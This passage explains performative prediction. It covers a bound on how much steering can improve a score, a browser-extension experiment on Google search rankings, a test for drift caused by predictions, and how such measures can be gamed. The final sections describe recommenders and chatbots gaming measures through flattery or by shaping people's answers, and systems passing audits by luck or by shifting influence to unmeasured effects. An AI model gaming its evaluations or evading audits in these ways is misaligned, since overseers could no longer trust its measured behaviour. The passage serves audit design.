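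Hardt and colleagues use this measure, P, to put an upper bound on how much steering can improve a score. They prove that the expected loss of a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data is at most 4LP higher than that of the best model that accounts for its own influence. L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For squared error on clicks, L is 1. If no available action could change more than one click in a hundred, P would be 0.01, and steering could reduce the error by at most 0.04.

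This result applies whatever the company's goal, but it requires an upper bound on performative power, and experiments usually give a lower bound. Experiments can therefore show that a company can steer responses more easily than they can rule it out.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated such a lower limit for online search. The study was motivated by the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers wrote a browser extension and recruited 85 people to use it for their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the results alone, swap two of the top three, or hide advertisements or shopping boxes. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible.

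Participants made about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google. When the extension left the results unchanged, the top result got 43 per cent of clicks. When it moved that result down one place, its share fell to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places removed more than half its clicks. On searches with shopping boxes, moving the top result down and adding boxes and advertisements above it together removed 66 per cent of its clicks.

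Whichever of the top three results the extension put first got the most clicks. Google could therefore have put any of the three first, and the clicks would have appeared to confirm its choice. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other two did there, so its ranking also reflected what people were looking for. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could find evidence of both the influence of position and people's preferences only by moving the results.

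The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact figures may not apply to other users. The researchers also made only small changes, partly because people notice when results get much worse. An experiment on Bing during the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week for that reason. Influencing clicks also doesn't establish a lasting effect on people, since a searcher may click on whatever is at the top without any change in what they want later.

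### Detecting drift caused by predictions

Engineers often monitor a system for *drift*, which is any change in the data that reaches it. Ordinary monitoring can detect that the data have changed but not whether the system's predictions caused it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that can distinguish the two. For a lender, it would work as follows:

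1. The lender divides applicants into two groups by some characteristic, such as income. It approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, whatever its model recommends.
2. After a fixed number of applications, it swaps the groups.
3. It repeats this many times and records how the mix of applicants changes during each period.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changes depend on which decisions the lender was making.

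If approvals attract similar applicants, whichever group the lender approves in a given period will tend to grow during that period. A recession would also change who applies, but its effect would not normally reverse every time the lender swapped the groups.

In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test raised a false alarm in at most 20 per cent of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues then added artificial feedback to data on loans and water quality, and the test detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. A standard detector, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, never detected the feedback because the feedback made the model more accurate.

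The new test has to start early, because once a model and the people it affects settle into a stable pattern, the data stop changing and the feedback becomes much harder to detect. Many services have used their recommenders for years, so it may already be too late for them. The test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which might be acceptable for films but not for medical treatment. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed drift of this kind, so they have not yet tried the test on one.

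### If a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures could become easier to game if developers trained systems to do well on it. A recommender rewarded for matching people's advance guesses could change their expectations before asking, or ask mostly about films for which their guesses were easy to predict. A recommender rewarded for giving people what they say they want could influence what they say, much as a chatbot can win approval through flattery.

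Random menus prevent a system from choosing easy questions, but it can still benefit from having changed the people who answer. If a year of crime dramas has turned viewers into crime fans, their choices from a random menu will be more predictable too. A company penalised for its measured performative power might reduce its influence over clicks while increasing its influence over something unmeasured, such as opinions. A system trained to avoid detectable drift could do well by quickly reaching a stable pattern.

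Researchers can use a randomised experiment to measure how much a system steers people. But if engineers run one as a live test and pick the version with the highest score, they can end up rewarding steering.

One reply is to keep some measurements out of training and use them only for occasional audits. A learning algorithm can adapt to an audit only if the results are used to update it or to choose which version to keep. The search experiment came close to this kind of audit, because outsiders designed it and ran it in people's own browsers. An auditor can also make gaming harder by changing the questions and recruiting new participants each time.

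An audit is useful only if someone acts on it, but rejecting versions that fail is itself a form of selection. Suppose a version that steers its users has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 20 such versions, each with an independent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The audit's protection therefore depends on limiting how often developers can try again and how much they learn from each failure.
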